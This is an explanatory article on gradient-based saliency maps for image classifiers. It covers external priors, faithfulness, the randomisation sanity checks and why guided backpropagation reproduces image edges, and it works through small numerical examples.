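# Priors and faithfulness in gradient-based saliency maps

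## What a gradient saliency map is and where priors enter it

A saliency map is an array of numbers, the same height and width as an image, that scores how much each pixel mattered to one output of a neural network. Researchers usually display it as a heatmap beside the image. If a network labels a photograph "gazelle", the bright parts of the map are the pixels that the method scored as mattering most to that label. Doctors and engineers want such maps because a network can be accurate on its test images and still respond to the wrong features.

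The simplest saliency map is the gradient map, which consists of the exact derivatives of the network's output with respect to the pixels. Computing it takes only the network and the image, but the result tends to look like static. Since 2013, researchers have proposed many methods that produce cleaner maps by adding something else, such as a reference image or a smoothing step. Researchers disagree about whether these additions make a map less faithful to the network.

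### Class scores, ReLU units and backpropagation

An image classifier takes pixel values and computes a class score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The classifier computes the scores through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of values from the layer below, using weights learned in training. Most units then apply ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

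Many layers in a convolutional network slide one small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. This is still a weighted sum, and *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) writes it as a matrix product. The image shrinks when a convolution with stride 2 moves the kernel two pixels at a time, or when max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window.

Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. A weighted sum multiplies the derivative by the same weights it used in the forward pass. A ReLU passes the derivative on if its input was positive and sets it to zero otherwise, while max-pooling passes it only to the position that held the largest value. A single backward pass gives the derivative for every pixel. Estimating these derivatives by changing each pixel slightly and rerunning the network would take more than 50,000 runs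 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

### The gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought this idea to large convolutional classifiers. They began with a linear score, S(I) = w·I + b, where the size of each weight plainly shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, whose weights are

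w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀.

Those weights are the gradient map. A colour pixel has three, one per channel, and Simonyan and his co-authors took the largest absolute value.

A network with two inputs, three hidden units and two classes is small enough to differentiate by hand. Let the input be (x₁, x₂) = (2, 1).

| Hidden unit | Value at (2, 1) | Derivative with respect to (x₁, x₂) | Weight for class A | Weight for class B |
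|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 1 | (1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 0 | (0, 0) | 3 | 1 |

Class A scores 1·3 − 2·1 + 3·0 = 1 and class B scores 2·3 − 1·1 + 1·0 = 5, so the network predicts B. The third unit is off and blocks the derivative. The gradients are therefore

- class A: 1·(1, 1) − 2·(1, −1) = (−1, 3)
- class B: 2·(1, 1) − 1·(1, −1) = (1, 3)

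A nudge confirms them. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 moves class A from 1 to 0.9 and class B from 5 to 5.1.

Taking absolute values, as in the 2013 recipe, turns both maps in this toy case into (1, 3) and removes the only difference between the classes. There is still a decent reason for the convention. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one would give gradients of opposite sign, though both are balls. They found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

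It also matters that the map uses the derivative of the class score, not of the probability. Both class scores rise by 3 for each unit of x₂, so x₂ dominates both maps. But a small change in x₂ doesn't change the gap between the scores, so it doesn't change the probabilities, which depend only on x₁. Simonyan et al. preferred scores when generating images to suit a class, because an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by pushing the other classes' scores down.

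### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient map measures local sensitivity, which is how fast the score changes when a pixel changes by a tiny amount. It does not measure how much the pixel contributed to the score. In a linear model, the weight wᵢ is the sensitivity and the product wᵢxᵢ is the contribution, so a pixel with value zero contributes nothing even if its weight is large.

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish two questions about a car detector. Sensitivity concerns "what makes this image more/less a car?", while the more basic question is what makes it a car at all. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a partly hidden rooster, in which sensitivity analysis marks pixels that, if changed, would reveal the hidden part of the bird. Changing them would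 probably raise the rooster score, but they are hardly the reason the network recognised a rooster.

Montavon and his co-authors show that in ReLU networks without bias terms, the products of derivative and input add up exactly to the score. In the small network, −1·2 + 3·1 = 1 for class A, and 1·2 + 3·1 = 5 for class B. But these products do not measure the effect of removing an input. The product for x₁ is −2 for class A, which suggests that setting x₁ to zero would raise the score from 1 to 3. The actual score at (0, 1) is 4, because the second hidden unit switches off and the third switches on as x₁ falls to zero. Sensitivity, contribution and the effect of removal are the same only in special cases, and much of the disagreement over saliency methods comes from treating them as one thing.

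### Why raw gradients look noisy

In gradient maps of real networks, bright pixels are scattered across the image, many of them far from the object. Smilkov and colleagues considered the possibility that these pixels really are central to the network's decision, but conjectured that the scatter arises because derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. They gradually changed one image in a random direction, by a total amount too small for a person to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for the pixel they tracked changed considerably.

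ReLU units make such jumps unavoidable. In the small network, the gradient for class A is (−1, 3) while x₁ exceeds x₂, and it changes abruptly to (−2, 4) at the boundary x₁ = x₂. A large network has a great many of these boundaries, and an image is never far from some of them.

Some of the grain comes from the way networks shrink images. An example in *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) uses a 16 by 16 image of ones, a kernel with the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a stride of 2. The gradient of the summed output repeats the kernel in every 2 by 2 block, so it contains a regular pattern of −1s even though the image is uniform. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a ResNet50, a common 50-layer classifier, fine-grained variation in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend,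 so training cannot be the cause.

Muzellec and her co-authors think the grain is an artefact that can be removed, and they have some evidence. They used the gradient to predict the network's output on slightly altered images, and the predictions were almost as good after they filtered out the finest detail. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) disagree in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained otherwise identical networks with smoother or sharper versions of ReLU, and on average the maps grew grainier as the function grew sharper, across datasets from small pictures of clothing to photographs. On their reading, the grain reflects sharp transitions in the function the network computes, and a method that smooths it away afterwards describes a substitute network.

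These findings are compatible. When max-pooling picks one pixel of four, a tiny change to that pixel alters the output and a tiny change to its neighbours does not, so the speckle accurately reflects the effects of infinitesimal changes. It may still reveal little about the effects of the larger changes that people care about. The experiment with smoothed ReLUs links the speckle to the network's function, but not to the features that decided any one prediction. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or a limitation of the method. Its method averages the noise away regardless, as most people do.

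### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the model computes, as opposed to what looks plausible to a person. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) also calls it soundness and lists it separately from agreement with human expectations. In the book's example, a doctor wants the system's actual reasoning and has little use for an explanation that only seems plausible to people.

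The visual appeal of a saliency map is therefore no evidence that the map is faithful. A crisp outline of a bird looks good whether or not the network used that outline.

Checking a map against the labelled object can mislead us more subtly, because the check produces a number. Simonyan and his co-authors used their maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition, and later researchers have scored maps by how often the brightest point falls on the object. But suppose a network has learned to recognise cars by the highway behind them, a kind of shortcut that Mucsányi and colleagues discuss. A faithful map of that network would highlight the road and score badly, while a misleading map that traced the car would score well. Location scores measure faithfulness only if we already know that the network relies on the object, which is usually what we are trying to find out.

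### Where external priors enter

An external prior is anything that shapes the map but comes neither from the trained model nor from the image under explanation. The word "prior" is a loose borrowing from statistics, where it means an assumption that one holds before seeing the data. There are five main places where one can get in:

- The backward rule. A method can replace the derivative at certain layers with another instruction, for instance to discard negative values at every ReLU. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that two well-known schemes with different motivations, ε-LRP and the Rescale version of DeepLIFT, amount to backpropagation with a modified gradient function, so they belong here as well.
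- The baseline input. Some methods compare the image with a reference picture, often a black one, that stands for missing information.
- Averaging. SmoothGrad takes the mean of the maps for many noisy copies of the image, and somebody has to decide how much noise to add.
- Constraints on the map. Methods that search for the decisive pixels cannot try every combination, so they restrict the search, for example to smooth or compact regions.
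- Upsampling. Layers near the output hold coarse grids, perhaps 7 by 7, and a method that works with them must stretch the result to the size of the image.

By this definition, the usual ways of displaying a map are also external priors, because people choose them outside the network. They include taking absolute values, merging the colour channels and capping the brightest one per cent of pixels. Smilkov and his co-authors report that without the cap, a map may come out almost entirely black.

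The traces that an architecture leaves in a gradient are not external, because kernel sizes, strides and pooling windows are part of the function that the network computes, even though they are not trained. The stride pattern in the 16 by 16 example comes from the convolution itself, but it isn't evidence of what a network has learned. A map can depend so heavily on the architecture that it hardly changes when random weights replace the trained ones, which is what sanity checks look for. The line between what is external and what belongs to the network is not perfectly sharp. Herdt and colleagues also removed checkerboard noise by training smoother replacements for the strided layers, with almost no loss of accuracy (76.05 per cent against 76.15 for a ResNet50). The resulting maps are exact gradients of a slightly different network.

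### Two positions

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) make the plainest case against external priors in *CAMERAS*, which introduces a method for sharpening coarse maps. They argue that heuristics and priors may influence the finished map and so compromise its fidelity to the model, and that a map should therefore come only from the model's own activations and gradients. This reasoning is attractive because a saliency map is supposed to be evidence about a network, and any part that comes from elsewhere would be there even if the network had learned something else. The researchers allow one possible outside influence on their own maps, the interpolation that resizes them, and keep it as simple as they can.

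Against this, Sarpong and Commey (2026) assert in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". In their comparison, the raw gradient gives zero to a pixel the function does not depend on, and two networks that compute the same function always get the same map. But its values do not in general add up to the score or to a change in it, and it can be near zero for a very important pixel where the score has levelled off. Mucsányi and his co-authors grant that the gradient correctly describes infinitesimal changes, but say that hardly anybody wants to know why a network made its prediction for this image rather than for one that differs from it infinitesimally. Any more useful question needs a comparison that the network does not supply.

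Both positions can be right about different additions. A black reference image changes what the map measures, and a reader who knows about it can take it into account. But if a backward rule draws much the same picture for any set of weights, the map mostly reflects the rule rather than the network. Both kinds of map can look equally convincing, so telling them apart takes an experiment on the network itself.

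## Randomisation sanity checks and how the methods score

One way to test a saliency map is to destroy what the network has learned and compute the map again. If the map stays the same, it cannot have been showing what the network learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into two tests they called sanity checks. The model randomisation test replaces learned weights with random ones. The data randomisation test compares maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. Neither test requires knowing the correct map, which is a great advantage because nobody knows it for a real network.

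### Replacing the learned weights

The main network in the experiments was Inception v3, a deep convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. It ranks the correct class among its top five for 93.9 per cent of test images. Adebayo and colleagues computed a map with the trained network, then re-initialised the block of layers nearest the output, including its biases and normalisation variables, and computed the map again for the same image. This first step randomised only the final scoring and left all the trained feature detectors intact. They then randomised the remaining blocks one at a time, down to the input, in a procedure they called cascading randomisation. After 17 steps nothing learned remained, and the network was in much the same state as before training.

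Cascading randomisation cannot show which layer is responsible for a change in the map, because its effects accumulate across layers. The researchers therefore also randomised one layer at a time, keeping the others at their trained values. They repeated the tests on small networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. One network had two convolutional layers and reached 99.2 per cent accuracy on MNIST, and another had only fully connected layers and reached 98.7 per cent. The random weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

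The small network with three hidden units and two classes can illustrate the first step of a cascade. At the input (2, 1) its gradient for class B was (1, 3), so x₂ ranked above x₁. Suppose that the hidden layer stays as it is and new random output weights for class B, say 1, 2 and −1, replace the old ones, 2, −1 and 1. The gradient becomes

1·(1, 1) + 2·(1, −1) = (3, −1),

and now x₁ ranks first. Ordinary backpropagation starts by multiplying by the output weights, so the gradient has to respond when they change. A method with a modified backward rule carries no such guarantee.

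### Training on shuffled labels

Both networks in the data randomisation test are trained, which partly answers a possible objection that a network with random weights makes no real predictions for a map to explain. Adebayo and colleagues permuted the training labels at random, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until it predicted the permuted label for more than 95 per cent of the training images. No rule connects the images with their new labels, so the network can reach that accuracy only by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new images.

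The researchers then computed maps for the same test images with this network and with one of the same architecture trained on the true labels. Because the first network has memorised arbitrary labels and the second has learned to recognise digits, a map that reflects what a network has learned should differ between them. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test only on the small networks, so it provides narrower evidence than the test with random weights.

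### Four measures of similarity

Neither test gives a verdict until someone decides how to measure the likeness of two maps. Adebayo and colleagues used four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation with absolute values. Ignore the signs, rank the pixels of each map by size, and compare the ranks. Without ties, the correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pixel's two ranks and n is the number of pixels. It equals 1 when the order is the same and is close to 0 when the two orders are unrelated.
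- Spearman rank correlation with the signs kept, so that a large negative value ranks at the bottom.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares average level, contrast and pattern within small windows, here five pixels wide. It equals 1 for identical images.
- The correlation of histograms of gradients (HOG). For each cell of 16 by 16 pixels, a histogram records the directions in which the map's own brightness changes. The score is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the histograms of the two maps.

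The choice between the first two measures, rank correlation with and without absolute values, can change the score substantially. Suppose a map of four pixels has the values (1, 2, −3, −4) before randomisation and (1, −2, 3, −4) after. With absolute values, both maps become (1, 2, 3, 4) and the correlation is 1. With signs, the ranks are (3, 4, 2, 1) before and (3, 2, 4, 1) after, so Σd² = 8 and the correlation is 0.2. Taking absolute values hides the fact that half the pixels have switched between evidence for the class and evidence against it.

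The researchers compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise to find out what unrelated maps score. The average scores were within 0.002 of zero on all four measures, so an average of 0.3 or 0.4 after randomisation is well above the result of comparing with noise.

Cosine similarity, the dot product of two maps divided by the product of their lengths, can stay high even when randomisation changes which pixels rank highest. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents a transformer classifier that produces its own importance map, and compares this map before and after full randomisation of the weights. The cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. However, the top-ranked tenths of the image before and after randomisation had an overlap of only 0.109, where chance gives 0.10, and the rank correlation was negative. The cosine is high because the values are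 all positive and fairly even. For example, the maps (1.2, 1.0, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.0, 1.2) rank their pixels in opposite orders but have a cosine of 0.95.

### Results by method

Adebayo and colleagues tested the gradient map and several methods that alter or build on it. The table shows the results for six of them, with those for the guided methods reflecting a later correction to the code.

| Method | How it makes the map | When the later layers become random | Result |
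|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Exact derivatives of the class score | The map changes | Passes |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average derivative, adds them up, drops negative values and enlarges the result | The map changes | Passes |
| Guided backpropagation | Backpropagates, but also discards negative gradients at every ReLU | The map stays the same | Fails |
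| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel | The fine detail stays | Fails |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value | The outline stays, the signs are scrambled | Depends on the measure |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the image, then multiplies by the difference between the two | The outline stays, the signs are scrambled | Depends on the measure |

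Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produce some of the sharpest and most attractive maps, but both fail the randomisation checks. Guided backpropagation fails because it sets negative gradients to zero, which removes most of the information that later layers contribute to the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM fails because it takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, even though its other component, Grad-CAM, passes on its own.

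The last two methods are harder to judge. As Inception v3 is randomised from the top layer down, the object in the photograph remains recognisable in their maps for several blocks, and SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values all reflect the resemblance. But the signed rank correlation falls to about zero almost as soon as the top layers are random. Both methods multiply by the input, which keeps the shape of the image in the map whatever the gradients are. In MNIST, for example, a black background pixel has the value zero, so its product with any derivative is also zero. The digit therefore shows up as clearly in the map of a network trained on shuffled labels as in the map of one trained on the correct labels.

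The signed values in these maps depend on the weights, so one could say that the methods pass. But people often display the maps as absolute values, and then the part that depends on the weights is the hardest to see. A doctor looking at such a map would have trouble telling a trained network from one with randomised weights.

### A bug in the original code

The published case against the guided methods was partly wrong. In *When Explanations Lie* (2019), Sixt and colleagues reported guided backpropagation maps that differed from those of 2018, and confirmed that a bug in the original implementation caused the difference. The bug kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when the randomisation had reached the early layers, so the original figures made both methods look insensitive to every weight in the network. With correct code, their maps change once the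 early layers are randomised.

The central finding held when Sixt and colleagues repeated the cascade on two other classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. When they randomised the last layer, the guided backpropagation maps stayed identical. SSIM was close to 1 for all the methods that failed, which also include several hand-designed relevance rules, while the maps of the remaining methods changed.

This failure is narrower than the one first published, but it still matters because it involves the last layer, whose weights turn features into class scores and make one class's score differ from another's. If a map stays the same when those weights are randomised, it can mark features that the network detects, but it cannot show why they count towards "gazelle" rather than another class.

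One illustration from 2018 now deserves less trust. Adebayo and colleagues trained an Inception v4 network to estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands, and showed guided backpropagation maps from the trained network and from a copy with entirely random weights. The maps were virtually indistinguishable. But the bug appeared when the early layers were random, as they are in that copy, so it may have caused the similarity. Finding out would require rerunning the comparison with a corrected implementation.

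### Later runs on other networks

Researchers still use the cascade in 2026, and now usually publish numbers where the original had mostly graphs. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on recognising crop diseases from photographs, runs it on 40 images of apple leaves to compare Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, the noise-averaging method. Its scores are average rank correlations with the trained network's map.

| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
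|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also blocks 14 to 17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Also blocks 10 to 13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Also blocks 6 to 9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| The whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad maps barely change when the classifier and the last feature block are randomised. *FedXCrop* calls this a partial failure and attributes it to low-level image structure unrelated to what the classifier learned. SmoothGrad had placed its highest point on the diseased spot more often than Grad-CAM did, but *FedXCrop* now treats that score with caution, because a map can highlight a conspicuous brown spot without relying on the classifier. The result comes from a small sample and a single model, so it should not be generalised to SmoothGrad as a whole.

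Grad-CAM does better, but the similarity between its maps and the originals doesn't drop to zero at once. This is roughly as expected, because when only the classifier is random, Grad-CAM still adds up trained channels with the wrong weights, and those channels are active in much the same places as before.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) ran the cascade on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. On the two convolutional networks, the gradient and Grad-CAM had the correlations closest to zero after randomisation, which agrees with the 2018 results. LRP-ε, a method that redistributes the class score backwards from layer to layer, kept an absolute rank correlation of 0.34 and a HOG correlation of 0.46 on VGG-16 even when every layer was random. In a ReLU network without bias terms, LRP-ε reduces to gradient times input, apart from its small stabilising term, so these figures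 fit the earlier finding that multiplying by the input preserves the outline of the image. On the transformer, the basic version of the paper's own method had the highest remaining correlation (0.45).

The same paper also measures more exactly where the problem arises. It treats a backward pass as a distribution over the routes from the output to the pixels, and compares this distribution in the trained and randomised networks. The distance between the two rose as soon as one layer was randomised and quickly levelled off near the value for two completely random networks, yet some of the maps still resembled the originals. For these methods, the backward calculation does depend on the learned weights, but summing the routes into one number per pixel loses that dependence. The paper still accepts that the maps fail, and rightly, since users see only the map.

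### The comparison with edge detectors

If a map changes little when the weights change, its content must come from somewhere else, most likely the image itself. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector involves no training and no classifier, so it gives the same result whatever network is being explained. Its output looked strikingly like the maps from some saliency methods.

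They also blanked out everything in a photograph except the edges and recomputed the maps. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same as they had for the full photograph.

Networks may well rely on edges, and a faithful map of such a network would consist of edges, so a map's resemblance to an edge image does not show that the map is wrong. But an edge image made without any network can look just as convincing, and a viewer who already knows that the network answered "bird" will readily accept an outline of the bird as the explanation.

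### Why a random convolution draws edges

The edges can appear even in plain gradients of an untrained network, and for a network with one layer it is possible to work out why. A linear model makes a useful contrast. If S = w·x, the gradient is w for every image, so random weights give a map of static with no trace of the picture in it. (Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives each weight times its pixel, which is a noisy copy of the picture.)

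Now consider a network that slides one 3 by 3 kernel w across a greyscale image x, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w∗x)ᵢⱼ).

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the ReLU at position (i, j) is on and 0 if it is off. A pixel away from the border feeds nine ReLUs, its own and the eight around it. It reaches each of them through a different weight of the kernel, and only those that are on pass a derivative back. The derivative at the pixel is therefore

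∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running over −1, 0 and 1.

This formula depends on the image only through the nine on-off values, not directly on the pixel's brightness, so the local pattern of active ReLUs determines the gradient. There are 2⁹ = 512 such patterns, so the interior of the map can contain at most 512 different values, however large the image is.

In an evenly coloured region, the kernel receives the same input at every position, so the ReLUs there are either all on or all off. The gradient is therefore constant across the region, equal to the sum of the nine weights if the ReLUs are on and zero if they are off. Along an edge, the kernel covers both dark and bright pixels, so some ReLUs may switch and change the gradient.

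A single row of pixels is enough to show this. In this example, each ReLU takes a weighted sum of a pixel and its left and right neighbours, and the row steps from a dark region of value 1 to a bright region of value 5. The table shows eight pixels from the middle of a long row, with the gradients for two arbitrary kernels.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
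| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient, kernel (1, −4, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, kernel (2, 1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the first kernel, the weighted sum is −1 in the dark region and −5 in the bright one, so the ReLUs are off in both. The sum is positive only at pixel 4, the last dark one, where it is 1·1 − 4·1 + 2·5 = 7. That ReLU gives its three weights to pixels 3, 4 and 5, and the rest of the row gets zero. With the second kernel, every ReLU is on except the one at pixel 4, where the sum is 2 + 1 − 5 = −2. Pixels 3, 4 and 5 lack that ReLU's contribution, so they differ from an otherwise flat row. Both kernels mark the step, although neither was learned in training or designed to find edges.

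An edge in the image shows up in the gradient only if it switches a ReLU on or off, which doesn't happen with every kernel. If all the kernel's weights are positive, every ReLU stays on across the step and the gradient is flat. Adebayo and colleagues suggested that a similar principle might hold in deep networks, where convolutional layers are stacked, but they did not prove it.

The example also explains why the gradient passes the sanity checks even though the gradients of a random network can trace edges. The two kernels mark the same place, but the first makes the edge pixels stand out strongly from a background of zero, while the second gives pixel 3 the lowest value in the row and pixel 5 the highest. A rank correlation detects that difference. A gradient map that passes may still reflect the picture's edges, and some of the edges in a trained network's map may come from the convolutional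 architecture alone.

### How much a failure or a pass proves

A failure matters because a method that gives the same map for two networks that have learned different things cannot be used to tell them apart. Suppose a hospital suspects that its bone-age network reads a technician's marker on the film and ignores the bones. A map that does not depend on what the network learned cannot confirm or dispel that suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues judged such a method inadequate for tasks such as debugging a model, finding outliers in the data and explaining the relationship a model has learned between inputs and outputs.

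They did not claim that the map is useless for every purpose. It may still reflect the architecture. Untrained convolutional networks can remove noise from a photograph or fill in missing parts, so their structure alone captures something about images. Someone studying that structure could use a map that ignores the weights, but most people who ask for an explanation of a prediction want to know how the trained network made it.

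A pass proves much less. Sarpong and Commey describe the two checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task at hand. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and print the noise as a map. Any change to the weights would produce entirely new noise, so the program would pass both tests with a near-perfect score even though its maps would explain nothing. Both tests measure whether a map changes, but neither specifies what it should change to. *Playing the Network Backward* likewise warns against taking its good scores for the gradient and Grad-CAM as evidence that those methods are faithful.

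Even a failed sanity check is open to some dispute, because Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of tasks in the original experiments confounded the results.

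## Guided backpropagation: discarding negative gradients

Guided backpropagation is the same as ordinary backpropagation, except that it also discards negative gradients at every ReLU. This change alone turns a grainy gradient map into something like a clean drawing of the object, but it also keeps the map the same when the last layer's weights are randomized.

### Three rules at a ReLU

A ReLU receives an input y in the forward pass and a gradient R from the layer above in the backward pass. The gradient map, guided backpropagation and an older method called DeconvNet differ in when they replace R with zero instead of passing it on.

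| Method | Passes R on if |
|---|---|
| Gradient | y > 0 |
| DeconvNet | R > 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | y > 0 and R > 0 |

The gradient follows the ordinary chain rule, which passes the backward signal R through a ReLU only if the unit was on. DeconvNet ignores whether the unit was on and passes R back only if it is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both conditions.

Discarding negative values removes evidence against a class, but it also removes some evidence for it. Suppose that a stripe detector partly suppresses a snout detector, which lowers the score for "cat". More stripes then raise the cat score, and the ordinary gradient includes this effect as the product of two negative derivatives. The guided pass stops at the snout detector, where R is negative, so it doesn't reach the stripes by that route. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*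 (2023), which uses a variant of the method, states that a pixel stands out only if it has a path to the output along which every ReLU is on and every derivative is positive.

### Pictures of what excites a unit

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation were originally methods for examining single units inside a network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to see which input pattern had caused a particular activation. They kept that activation, set the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse. At max-pooling layers, DeconvNet returned each value to the position of the original maximum, which the forward pass had recorded in a "switch". It then applied a ReLU and filtered the result with the transposed kernels. The ReLU makes sense here because activity in the layer below cannot be negative, so a reconstruction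 of it shouldn't be either, but this reasoning doesn't justify applying a ReLU to derivatives.

Zeiler and Fergus used the pictures to improve AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They saw that the first layer had few filters for medium-sized detail and that its stride of 4 caused artefacts in the second layer. They shrank the first layer's filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 and halved the stride, and the network classified better.

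In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without max-pooling, so it had no switches, and DeconvNet produced no recognisable structure for its higher layers. They added the forward condition, y > 0, and got sharp pictures. They dropped negative gradients because these belong to units that reduce the activation of the unit under study, which is reasonable for seeing what excites that unit. They stated that neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient. This becomes a problem when someone starts the same backward pass from a class score and reads the picture as the reason for a prediction.

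### The rules on the small network

The small network has only one hidden layer, so each rule acts once. At the input (2, 1), the third hidden unit is off. The gradients reaching the hidden layer are the output weights, which are 1, −2 and 3 for class A and 2, −1 and 1 for class B. The DeconvNet calculation also uses the derivative of the third unit's weighted sum, which is (−1, 1).

| Method | What passes for A | Map for A | What passes for B | Map for B |
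|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, −2, 0 | (−1, 3) | 2, −1, 0 | (1, 3) |
| DeconvNet | 1, 0, 3 | (−2, 4) | 2, 0, 1 | (1, 3) |
| Guided backpropagation | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 1) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 2) |

Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, which makes the two guided maps identical. The map for class A also wrongly indicates that raising x₁ raises the score. Raising x₁ actually lowers the score through the second hidden unit, which the guided rule discards.

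DeconvNet makes a different mistake by counting the third unit for A even though that unit is off. Its map for A is therefore (−2, 4), the true gradient on the other side of the boundary x₁ = x₂. Its map for B matches the gradient only by coincidence.

The example is also a small randomisation test. Replacing A's output weights with B's changes the gradient for class A from (−1, 3) to (1, 3), while the guided map is still (1, 1) after rescaling. But if the new weights are 1, 2 and −1, guided backpropagation keeps the second hidden unit's gradient and the map becomes (3, −1). In such a small network the sign of one weight can change the whole map, so the example can't explain why guided maps of large networks are so stable.

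### Why the map copies the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed a three-layer network (counting the input) with N convolutional filters, a ReLU and a fully connected output. The weights are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and standard deviation c.

Let y now stand for one small patch of the image, wᵢ for the i-th filter, and vᵢ for the weight that connects this filter's output at the patch to the class score. Before rescaling, the patch contributes this to the guided map:

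Σᵢ max(vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ · 1[wᵢ·y > 0],

where the last factor is 1 if the filter is on and 0 if it is off. The gradient has the same formula with vᵢ in place of max(vᵢ, 0). The argument then has three steps.

1. A filter is on only if it points at least slightly in the direction of the patch. Among such filters, the components at right angles to y cancel on average, while the components along y are all positive. The average of wᵢ · 1[wᵢ·y > 0] is therefore c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖, a faint copy of the patch.
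2. The average of max(vᵢ, 0) is also c/√(2π), which is positive. The output weights are independent of the filters, so with many filters the sum comes close to N · c²/(2π) · y/‖y‖.
3. Returning all the patches to their places and adding them where they overlap gives approximately the original image, provided that the patches have similar norms ‖y‖. If they don't, dividing by the norm makes dim patches as prominent as bright ones.

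The result does not depend on the class. The second step fails for the true gradient because vᵢ is negative as often as it is positive, so the copies of the patch cancel. Nie et al. show that the remainder is approximately Gaussian noise.

A two-pixel example shows the cancellation. The filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each occurs twice, once with output weight 1 and once with −1. For the patch (1, 0), only the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) are active. The gradient is (1, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, −1) = (0, 0). The guided rule keeps only the copies with positive output weights and gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is twice the patch. An opposite class, with the sign of every output weight reversed, would have the same guided map.

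This is consistent with the random convolution, whose plain gradient showed edges. That network summed its ReLUs with equal positive weights, so it had no negative gradients to discard, and the guided rule would have given the same map. Random output weights of both signs turn the gradient into noise.

### Filter size and max-pooling

The number of filters needed for a good copy grows with filter size. With p weights per filter, an error of ε requires on the order of p/ε² filters, ignoring smaller factors. A 3 by 3 filter over three colour channels has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 requires at most a few thousand filters. A unit in a fully connected layer is in effect a filter as large as the image, so the same formula gives about 15 million units for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

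The experiments fit this well. A random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable guided map of a cat, while a fully connected one with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. Even on a smaller, 64 by 64 pixel image, 70,000 fully connected units did worse than 64 convolutional filters. The clean look of guided maps thus depends on the convolutional architecture as well as the backward rule.

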